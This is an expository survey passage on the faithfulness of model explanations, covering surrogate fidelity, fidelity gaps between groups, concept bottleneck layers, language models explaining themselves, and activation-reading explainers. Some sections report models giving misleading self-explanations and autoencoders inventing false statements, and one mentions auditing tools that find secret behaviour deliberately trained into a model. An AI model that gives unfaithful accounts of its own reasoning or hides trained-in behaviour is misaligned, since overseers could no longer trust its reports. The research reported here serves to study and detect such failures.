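A surrogate's coefficients can be unreliable even when its outputs are fairly close to the model's. *φ-Table* (2025) selects the features with the largest SHAP values, fits a surrogate to them and checks whether its coefficients remain stable when the data are resampled. On air-quality and power-plant data, both fidelity and stability were high. On aircraft-noise and concrete-strength data, the coefficients were stable but fidelity was only moderate. On California housing data, fidelity was also moderate, but the coefficients were the least stable of all. An analyst who wants to tell a manager that "higher income raises the prediction" therefore needs to check both fidelity and stability.

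### The linearity score

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) asked whether a high-fidelity surrogate keeps what makes a neural network more accurate than a simple model. Eshbaugh presented the work in April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Let f be the network and g the linear function closest to it in mean squared error. The linearity score is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] ÷ Var(f(x))

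where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. This is the R² measure of fidelity, applied to the best linear surrogate, so a score near 0 means that no weighted sum of the inputs describes the network. The score doesn't measure whether the data are linear. A network that has failed to learn a curve in the data may score close to 1.

Eshbaugh compared a linear baseline trained on the true outcomes, a neural network trained on the same outcomes, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs. In the table, the last three columns measure accuracy against the true outcomes:

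| Data | λ(f) | Baseline R² | Network R² | Surrogate R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic: x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The synthetic data were a check on the score. The function x·sin(x) is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line over the range from −4 to 4 is flat and captures none of the curve's variation. The network learned the curve almost perfectly, and λ(f) was correctly close to zero.

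The most important result is the insurance one, where the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but predicted costs less accurately than the baseline, and so captured none of the network's gain over it.

Some of this is unavoidable because the baseline is the linear function that best fits the costs, so no linear surrogate can do better on the same data, however closely it follows the network. The rise from 0.78 to 0.87 has to come from the nonlinear part of the network, which the surrogate leaves out. That part makes up only 8% of the variance in the network's output, so omitting it barely lowers the fidelity score.

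The surrogate's further drop to 0.67 is less reliable. If all three models had been least-squares fits scored on the same cases, the surrogate's extra error (0.33 − 0.22 = 0.11 of the variance in costs) would equal the part of the network's error that a weighted sum of the inputs could remove. The network's total error was 0.13, so removing 0.11 with a linear correction would have raised its R² to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. The calculation may not hold on new test cases, but the drop is large enough to suggest that something unusual about this network or this split of the data caused it.

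Eshbaugh also trained a network on California homes in the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the homes it had not seen at either end:

| Homes tested | λ(f) | Network's error (RMSE) | Surrogate's error (RMSE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 10% by income | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% by income | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same for middle and highest incomes, but the network was more accurate than the surrogate for middle incomes and less accurate for the highest. A user who knew only the fidelity couldn't have told which model to prefer. Because a fidelity of 0.65 isn't high, this result is weaker evidence about closely matching surrogates than the insurance result is. However, λ(f) fell by more than half for the poorest homes, which shows that a fidelity figure from one population may not hold for another.

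### A thousand yes-or-no decisions

The same problem is easier to see with simple decisions. Suppose a bank's model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, its surrogate is right in 810, and the two agree in 920:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive model right | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| Predictive model wrong | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The predictive model and its surrogate agree in 920 of 1,000 cases, so fidelity is 92%. Both are right in 790 of those cases and wrong in 130. They disagree in the other 80, and the predictive model is right in 60 of them.

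With only two possible answers, the predictive model can be right where the surrogate is wrong only if the two disagree. Fidelity on those 60 cases is therefore zero, and an employee who looks at the surrogate will find reasons for the opposite decision. Suppose the bank could also have reached 81% accuracy with a readable model trained directly on repayments. The predictive model would then make a net 40 more correct decisions per 1,000 than the readable one. The surrogate explains none of that gain, and most of its disagreements with the predictive model are cases the predictive model gets right.

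The example follows a general rule. Let p be the share of cases in which only the predictive model is right, and q the share in which only the surrogate is right. With two possible answers, the models disagree in exactly these cases, so

accuracy gap = |p − q| ≤ p + q = 1 − fidelity

Here the gap is 0.04 and the bound is 0.08. The gap equals the bound when the same model is right in every disagreement. With three or more possible answers, the models can disagree and both be wrong, so p + q is at most 1 − fidelity and the bound still holds.

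The bound also limits a surrogate's fidelity. If a bank's model is five points more accurate than any tree with ten leaves, no ten-leaf tree can match more than 95% of its decisions. A surrogate with 99% fidelity is at most one point less accurate than the model, and the bank might consider using the surrogate instead.

In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results, the network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the extracted tree, and the two disagreed in 5.9% of cases. If there were only two possible diagnoses, the network alone was right in 4.3% of cases and the tree alone in 1.6%, so the network was right in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements, much as in the invented example.

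Some researchers now set several tests at once. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined large networks that make predictions from tables, and it counts a simple rule as a faithful surrogate only if the rule passes four:

- Its outputs have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
- Its case-by-case agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.8 on a scale called κ.
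- It continues to track the model when researchers intervene on the model's internals.

The bank's surrogate fails the accuracy test by one point. Whether it passes the κ test depends on the share of applicants each model approves, because κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). At 92% fidelity, κ is 0.84 if both models approve half of all applicants (chance agreement 50%), but only 0.56 if both approve 90% (chance agreement 82%).

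### Differences between groups

A surrogate may also describe the model better for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four data sets, without telling the models which group anyone belonged to. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. The table shows how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the predictive model was a neural network, in percentage points:

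| Prediction (groups compared) | LIME | GAM | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending (race) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large on the bar exam data and small on the intensive care and reoffending data. For logistic regression, no gap exceeded 3.7 points. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority. Comparing that group with the average can understate the difference between groups, because the larger group dominates the average. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points.

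SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when it used all the features, because its shares add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features, as analysts often do to keep an explanation short. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) looked at other properties, such as stability and sparsity, and found SHAP among the methods more likely to treat groups unequally. A zero fidelity gap is therefore weak evidence that explanations are equally good for all groups.

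A surrogate used to check a model for discrimination can distort the gap between two groups' approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the distortion equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 58% of women, while its surrogate approves 61% and 53%. The surrogate's errors are +1 point for men and −5 for women, so the gap grows from two points to eight. With equal numbers of men and women, the surrogate's fidelity could still be 97%. A high-fidelity surrogate can also look fairer than the model it describes, a risk that Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, consider inherent in post-hoc explanation.

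In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated data for 20,000 people and explained the resulting models with LIME to find what causes fidelity gaps between groups. The gap was largest when a feature related to the outcome differently in each group, as when longer working hours raise income more for one sex than for the other. When this difference was strong, the gap reached 27.6 points for a neural network but no more than 0.6 for logistic regression. When the training data lacked part of one group's range, the gap reached about 4.5 points.

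Adding more people from the underrepresented group did not always narrow the gap. For models that did not use group membership, raising that group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% left the gap at about 0.2 points. On real income data, the same change cut the gap from 3.8 to 1.4 points for one logistic regression but barely changed it for one of the neural networks.

Other remedies had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME's local models with extra weight on the points they had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps on three data sets but not on the reoffending data. Fitting the tree to equal numbers from each group didn't help consistently, and it widened the gap for one intensive-care model. Making the bar exam neural network fairer reduced the tree's gap between racial groups from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap was still 7.0 points in AUROC, which measures how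 well the tree's scores rank the cases that the network labels positive above the rest.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law-school admissions officer who relies on explained predictions. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in decision accuracy between men and women, enough to affect over 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year. They based the officer's behaviour on user studies of a different task, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its estimated size.

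Similar differences appear in text. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. Faithfulness differed significantly by gender even when the researchers trained the models only on balanced data, which suggests that the explanation methods are a cause. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found a less direct cause in explanations written by language models. The models made mistakes with certain feature values regardless of who the person was, but those values were more common in some groups.

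### Comparing the two models' reasons

None of these fidelity figures establishes that the surrogate relies on the same features as the model. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes two ways to check. An analyst can compute SHAP values for both models on the same inputs and count how many top features the two have in common. The analyst can also find the input changes that would reverse each model's decision and compare them.

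Suppose the bank's model ranks card balances, late payments and postcode highest, while its surrogate ranks card balances, income and length of residence highest. The models share only one of their top three features, even if they make the same decisions. A low overlap is a warning sign but not proof of a fault, since SHAP can divide importance among correlated features differently in each model. An analyst can avoid that ambiguity by testing the explanation method on a model simple enough to read, though success there doesn't guarantee success on a complex one.

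Some explanations use concepts such as "striped" instead of input features and give each concept an importance. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) found that two earlier faithfulness measures ignored those importances, so shuffling them would not have changed an explanation's score. The paper proposes replacing these measures with SURF, which builds a linear surrogate from the importances shown to the user and compares it with the model on every output.

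### Concept layers that learn the wrong concepts

A *post-hoc concept bottleneck model* adds a readable layer to a trained image classifier. The new layer converts the network's internal activations into scores for named concepts, and a final classifier predicts the class from those scores alone. A user might read that the model identified a bird by its yellow belly.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether a concept layer's scores track the concepts they are named after. They call a layer faithful if, for example, its "red" score tracks whether the object is red, which is different from identifying what the original network relied on. Training the layer requires images with concept labels, which are scarce, so developers borrow labelled images from another collection or use "surrogate labels" from a second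 model that connects images with words.

Developers usually judge a model with a concept layer by how well it classifies images. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed why this is a poor test by replacing the concept layer with random numbers. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random "concepts", and layers with real concepts did only marginally better than random layers of the same size. Random layers can do well because they can preserve the information in the network's activations. For example, if the activations are two numbers, a and b, the final classifier can recover both from the scores 2a + b and a − b, whatever concepts those scores are named after.

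The researchers then used synthetic images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared the trained final classifier with a fixed rule that assigns each class from its correct concepts. For example, an image must score as red, striped and square to be classed as a red striped square. The fixed rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

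| Training of the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 25% of labels wrong at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Surrogate labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Surrogate labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Surrogate labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

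The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not show which concept layers were wrong. Grounding DINO's 85% concept accuracy was also misleading, because the model often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a layer that usually predicts "absent" can be right most of the time and still be useless for identifying the object.

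Developers can detect problems caused by unfamiliar images without concept labels for their own task by training a classifier to distinguish the borrowed images from the task's images. The easier the two sets are to tell apart, the less developers should trust the concept layer. In the synthetic tests, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the layer's actual errors.

Errors in surrogate labels are harder to diagnose. Random mistakes did little harm because they cancelled out in training, but systematic mistakes, such as labelling "boat" wherever there is water, teach the layer the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the network's activations. The correlation alone can mislead. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but Grounding DINO's labels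 led to the worst result under the fixed rule.

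## Experiments in which one language model explains another

Both models can also be language models. Researchers call the one being explained the *target model* and the one that writes the explanation the *explainer model*. The explanation is ordinary prose, and a sentence such as "age was the deciding factor" doesn't return an output for every input, so researchers can't compute its fidelity directly. Instead, they either compare it with the results of experiments on the target or test whether it helps a reader predict the target's other answers.

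Unlike a bank's scoring model, a language model can explain its own output, so a separate explainer may be at a disadvantage. People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from outward signs. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses what it would mean for a language model. The *privileged access hypothesis* is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among four core hypotheses in the study of models' internals.

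The standard test is to train the target model and a second model on the same facts about the target. If the target explains itself better than the second model explains it, the shared training data can't account for the difference.

### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three kinds of explanation. For each kind, they ran an existing procedure on the target model to get the right answers, then fine-tuned explainer models to produce them.

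- **Feature descriptions.** At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A feature is a direction in the space of these numbers. If the activations point strongly in one direction on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The right answers were labels from Neuronpedia, a public database, and a language model had written those labels after looking at examples.
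- **Activation patching.** The researchers ran the target on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded the new answer. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.
- **Input ablation.** The target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

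The target stayed fixed throughout, so even the "self-explainer" was strictly a second model, a retrained copy of the target. The table shows how well several explainers described the internals of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
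| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

In the first column, a language model judged how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. For the other two columns there were no labels, so a "simulator" model read the description and predicted where the activation would be strong. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations, times 100.

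The copy beat Qwen by only six points on unseen features, which resemble the training data, but by 29 points on whole activations, where Qwen did worse than looking up the most similar training feature.

However, the copy did no better than Llama-3-8B, a different model with the same architecture and similar training. The scores seem to depend on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. On one measure the similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the Instruct version, 21% for the aligned 70B model and 0.1% for Qwen, and the scores mostly follow that order. To align the 70B model, the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's activations into the larger model's, which raised its score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. So at least part of the "privileged access" comes from compatible formats, and a closely related model can have it too.

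A closely related model can explain a target better than a copy of the target can. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, a copy of it scored 43.5, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. This contradicts the hypothesis if "itself" means the same model, but fits a looser version that includes closely related models.

The other two tasks used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each as both target and explainer. The scores are percentages of exactly correct predictions:

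| Task | Target | Copy of the target | The other model | Target without training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Activation patching | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removing the hint | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removing the hint | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The copy did better in all four comparisons. The last column shows that untrained models almost never predicted the experiment's result correctly, which is just as important for anyone who plans to ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. On the hint task, untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that its answer would change, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it changed in about half.

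When Li, Guo and colleagues withheld the inserted activation from the Qwen copy, its patching score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the Llama explainer's score with the activation. So most of the copy's advantage on this task doesn't depend on reading that activation. The copy may tend to answer such prompts the way the target does.

The copy also needed much less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on the feature-description measures, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen. This matters because labelling features is expensive.

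A model wrote the labels and can be wrong, so a low score can reflect an error in the label instead of one by the explainer. The simulator predicted activations slightly better from the trained copy's descriptions (45.1) than from the Neuronpedia labels (43.3) that the copy had learned to imitate. The researchers also read 100 descriptions that the judge had scored as zero, and found that only about 27 were straightforward mistakes by the explainer, while the label was at fault in over 40. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not", which the explainer described as contrasts, but its label was about computational terms.

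### Explanations that help predict other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation by how useful it is for prediction, which avoids the need for correct explanations. It tests 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions from seven data sets. A typical question is whether a patient with a given description has heart disease.

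The test goes like this:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another real case from the same data set that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
4. The predictor tries again after reading the explanation.

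The score is the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

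On average across five predictors, every model's explanations improved prediction. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, equivalent to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But a sensible explanation might help whichever model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used predictors from outside both families.

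| Family of the target | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning that most of these models write before answering, which another model can't see. The Gemma models don't write such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest.

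The differences are also small in practical terms. An outside model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. If a predictor starts at 70% accuracy, the largest difference in the table amounts to about 1.3 extra correct predictions per hundred. A competent outside model can therefore work out most of what makes these explanations useful by using the question and the answer.

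An explanation with a high NSG can also be incomplete. The researchers estimated that a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, while the actual explanations reached 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. The explanations left out at least half of the predictable part of each model's behaviour.

Averages also obscure the 5% to 15% of explanations that were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, again killing the men. NSG was only 6.0% on these dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes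 data set.

Mayne and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness", but it is closer to what earlier sections called fidelity because it depends only on outputs. An explanation with a high NSG, like a surrogate with perfect fidelity, can still name the wrong feature if that feature correlates closely with the right one in the data.

### Evidence against privileged access

The most demanding recent test used behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that searches a model's responses for odd behaviour and then edits the prompts to find the cause. Most of the prompts came from real users. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. After CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30.

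Each experiment yields a claim known to be true or false, such as "renaming the parameters would change this behaviour". Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge such claims, once about themselves and once about each other, using 23,944 examples each time. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and read only the transcript, did about as well as all four trained versions.

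These are almost the same two models as in Li, Guo and colleagues' hint experiment, which did find an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues say they aren't sure why the results differ. One possibility is that the effect is fragile. Binder and colleagues, who devised this kind of test, found no advantage with hints using GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Another is that CHIVE's wider range of behaviour requires more training data, because both models must first learn what the target generally does before any inside knowledge can make a difference.

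The two groups also disagree about untrained explanations. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the models' ordinary explanations of their odd behaviour didn't help anyone predict it. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues used questions with a short list of features and a yes-or-no answer. Such answers may be much easier to explain than a strange mistake in a long conversation.

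Older results on whether models have privileged access to their own workings are "mixed", according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one experiment it describes, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models'.

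Some apparent self-knowledge also has a simpler explanation. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a language model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work by Song and colleagues, which showed that such reports follow the style of the text the model has just written, whatever the actual temperature, so anyone who read the text could make the same guess.

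On this evidence, a model has an advantage in explaining itself on some narrow tasks, but it would be unwise to assume one elsewhere. If a company uses a separate language model to explain its main model, the explanations lose little predictive value on questions like Mayne and colleagues'. They may lose a lot if the explainer has to read the main model's activations.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

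Most companies use the strongest language models through a paid service and can't see their internals. A researcher may therefore study an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, and hope that the findings apply to the closed one. The open model then serves as an explanation model, although it was not fitted to the closed model.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, tested when this is justified. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families at four levels:

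- *Prediction fidelity* is agreement on the answer and how strongly each model favours it.
- *Attribution fidelity* is agreement on which parts of the prompt matter.
- *Mechanistic fidelity* is agreement between the models' internal responses.
- *Cross-level fidelity* is how well one model's internals predict which parts of the prompt matter to the other.

The main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The log-odds of "yes", written ℓ, is log P(yes) − log P(no). A sentence's attribution is how much ℓ falls when the researchers delete that sentence. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with the full passage and 60% without the second sentence, ℓ falls from 2.20 to 0.41, so that sentence's attribution is 1.79.

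Fidelity at each level is r², the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. The table gives the median over pairs of models:

| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
| --- | --- |
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Attributions of sentences | 0.451 |
| Attributions of single words | 0.168 |
| Attention patterns (open models only) | 0.904 |
| One model's attention with the other's sentence attributions | 0.002 |

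Two models that give similar answers can disagree considerably about which parts of the text support those answers, especially for single words. Noise can't explain the disagreement about sentences. Repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913, so two models that agreed fully could have scored far above 0.451.

Attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each earlier word as it processes the text, are a popular shortcut for explaining how a model works. They were very similar across models, but one model's attention was almost useless for identifying which sentences affected the other's answer, so similar attention patterns don't show that two models work in the same way.

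Models agree more on predictions than on attributions partly because good models tend to agree on the right answer. Chlenski and colleagues checked this by splitting the questions by their correct answer. Among questions whose answer was "yes", prediction fidelity fell to 0.498 and attribution fidelity was 0.428. Among the "no" questions, the two were 0.407 and 0.429. When they kept only the questions that both models got right, attributions agreed much better than predictions did (0.559 against 0.214 for "yes"). So models don't always agree more on answers than on reasons. It is safer to conclude that a high prediction score over a mixed set of questions is weak evidence of agreement on reasons, just as the fidelity of a bank's surrogate depends on the mix of applicants.

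Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, worked well on some questions. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions Qwen was right only 47% of the time, and its confidence in its own answer did not predict when it would be right.

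An auditor can run the first two tests on any closed model whose provider reveals the probabilities of its answers. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers don't reveal these probabilities. An auditor who uses an open model as a stand-in for one of those models can't check the stand-in with these two tests.

### Explainers that put activations into words

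Other explainers read the target's activations directly and describe them in English. Researchers introduced three main versions:

- Pan and colleagues' LatentQA method fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation oracles, from an earlier paper led by Karvonen, extend this training to more kinds of question. An oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the target, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.
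- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders need no questions. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

The rebuilding step makes it possible to score the autoencoder's descriptions without a person specifying what a good description would be. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the second model's reconstruction, both scaled to length 1, the reward for a description is −‖h − ĥ‖², which is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

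A description can help to rebuild an activation without being true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the statements in such descriptions against the text the target had been reading. For the four autoencoders Anthropic had released, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the statements. In one source text, "Jonn Hart" was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave his real name variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The invented names probably still helped, because the second model could infer from them that the text was about somebody's real name.

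Still, a separate language model given only a description could answer multiple-choice questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, the descriptions became more informative as the rebuilding improved, but also more error-prone and worse written. Across training, the quality of the rebuilding correlated with an index of false statements and writing defects at 0.78 to 0.96 for three models. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

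Lek and colleagues also found that an informative description can get no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of those two directions is zero, as is the average of all four. The second model's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the description gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations. It kept much of the gain in usefulness, with fewer writing defects and slower growth in false statements.

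Their check compares descriptions with the source text, but a statement the text doesn't support could in principle describe something the target model had inferred. Even so, accurately rebuilding an activation from a description is weak evidence that the description is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a case from Chalnev, who trained a similar system. Its descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear classifiers were better at determining what those activations represented.

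### Where the explainer's information comes from

A correct description may reveal nothing about the target's internals, because the explainer could have worked it out from the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared explainers trained with Pan and colleagues' method, which read the target's activations, with the same language model given only the text. With Llama 3.1, both approaches got 64% of the questions right on average. With Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the average was 68% from the text alone and 61% from the activations.

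They then rebuilt the input text from the activations and asked a model to answer from the rebuilt text. This worked about as well as the explainer on most question types, so an explainer could pass the test by recovering the prompt and answering from its own general knowledge.

This becomes a serious problem when the two models have learned different facts. Suppose the explainer has learned which country a person named Alice comes from, but the target has not. If the explainer is asked to infer her country from the target's activations, it may give the right answer from its own training, and the reader will wrongly conclude that the target has learned it too. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that explainers did make up answers in this way in experiments that gave them information the target lacked. They conclude that a more capable explainer can be less faithful.

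Using an unrelated explainer doesn't solve this. When Ministral read Llama's activations, its accuracy was at most 20% on every type of question, whereas Llama scored between 41% and 84% when reading its own. As in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments, an explainer seems to read a target's internals well only if its own are similar. But a close copy also shares most of the target's knowledge, which makes it hard to tell which model's knowledge a description reflects.

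Karvonen and colleagues also tried activation explainers on the CHIVE claims, where a description is useful only if it helps to predict what the target does. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each edit would change Gemma-3-27B's behaviour, first from the transcript alone and then with a tool. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What the predictor could use | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
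| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder (a list of active features) | 0.812 |

No tool helped the predictor, and the natural language autoencoder lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 3 of the 479 claims where such a connection existed.

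Some descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked about goals set by streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and since xqc is one, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor had answered correctly when it was given only the transcript.

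The same kinds of tools do help investigators find behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model, such as keeping a secret word. The word shows up in the activations but not in the prompt, so an investigator knows what to look for. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, and it is difficult to work out which part of the prompt matters.

Users also need to know when to believe an explainer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that an oracle's answers come with no measure of confidence. They compared five ways to estimate one on the secret-word task. The best was to have the oracle score each word on a list of possible answers. This also gave more correct answers than the other methods, but the investigator must be able to list the possible answers in advance.

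## Experiments on whether explanations earn or mislead trust

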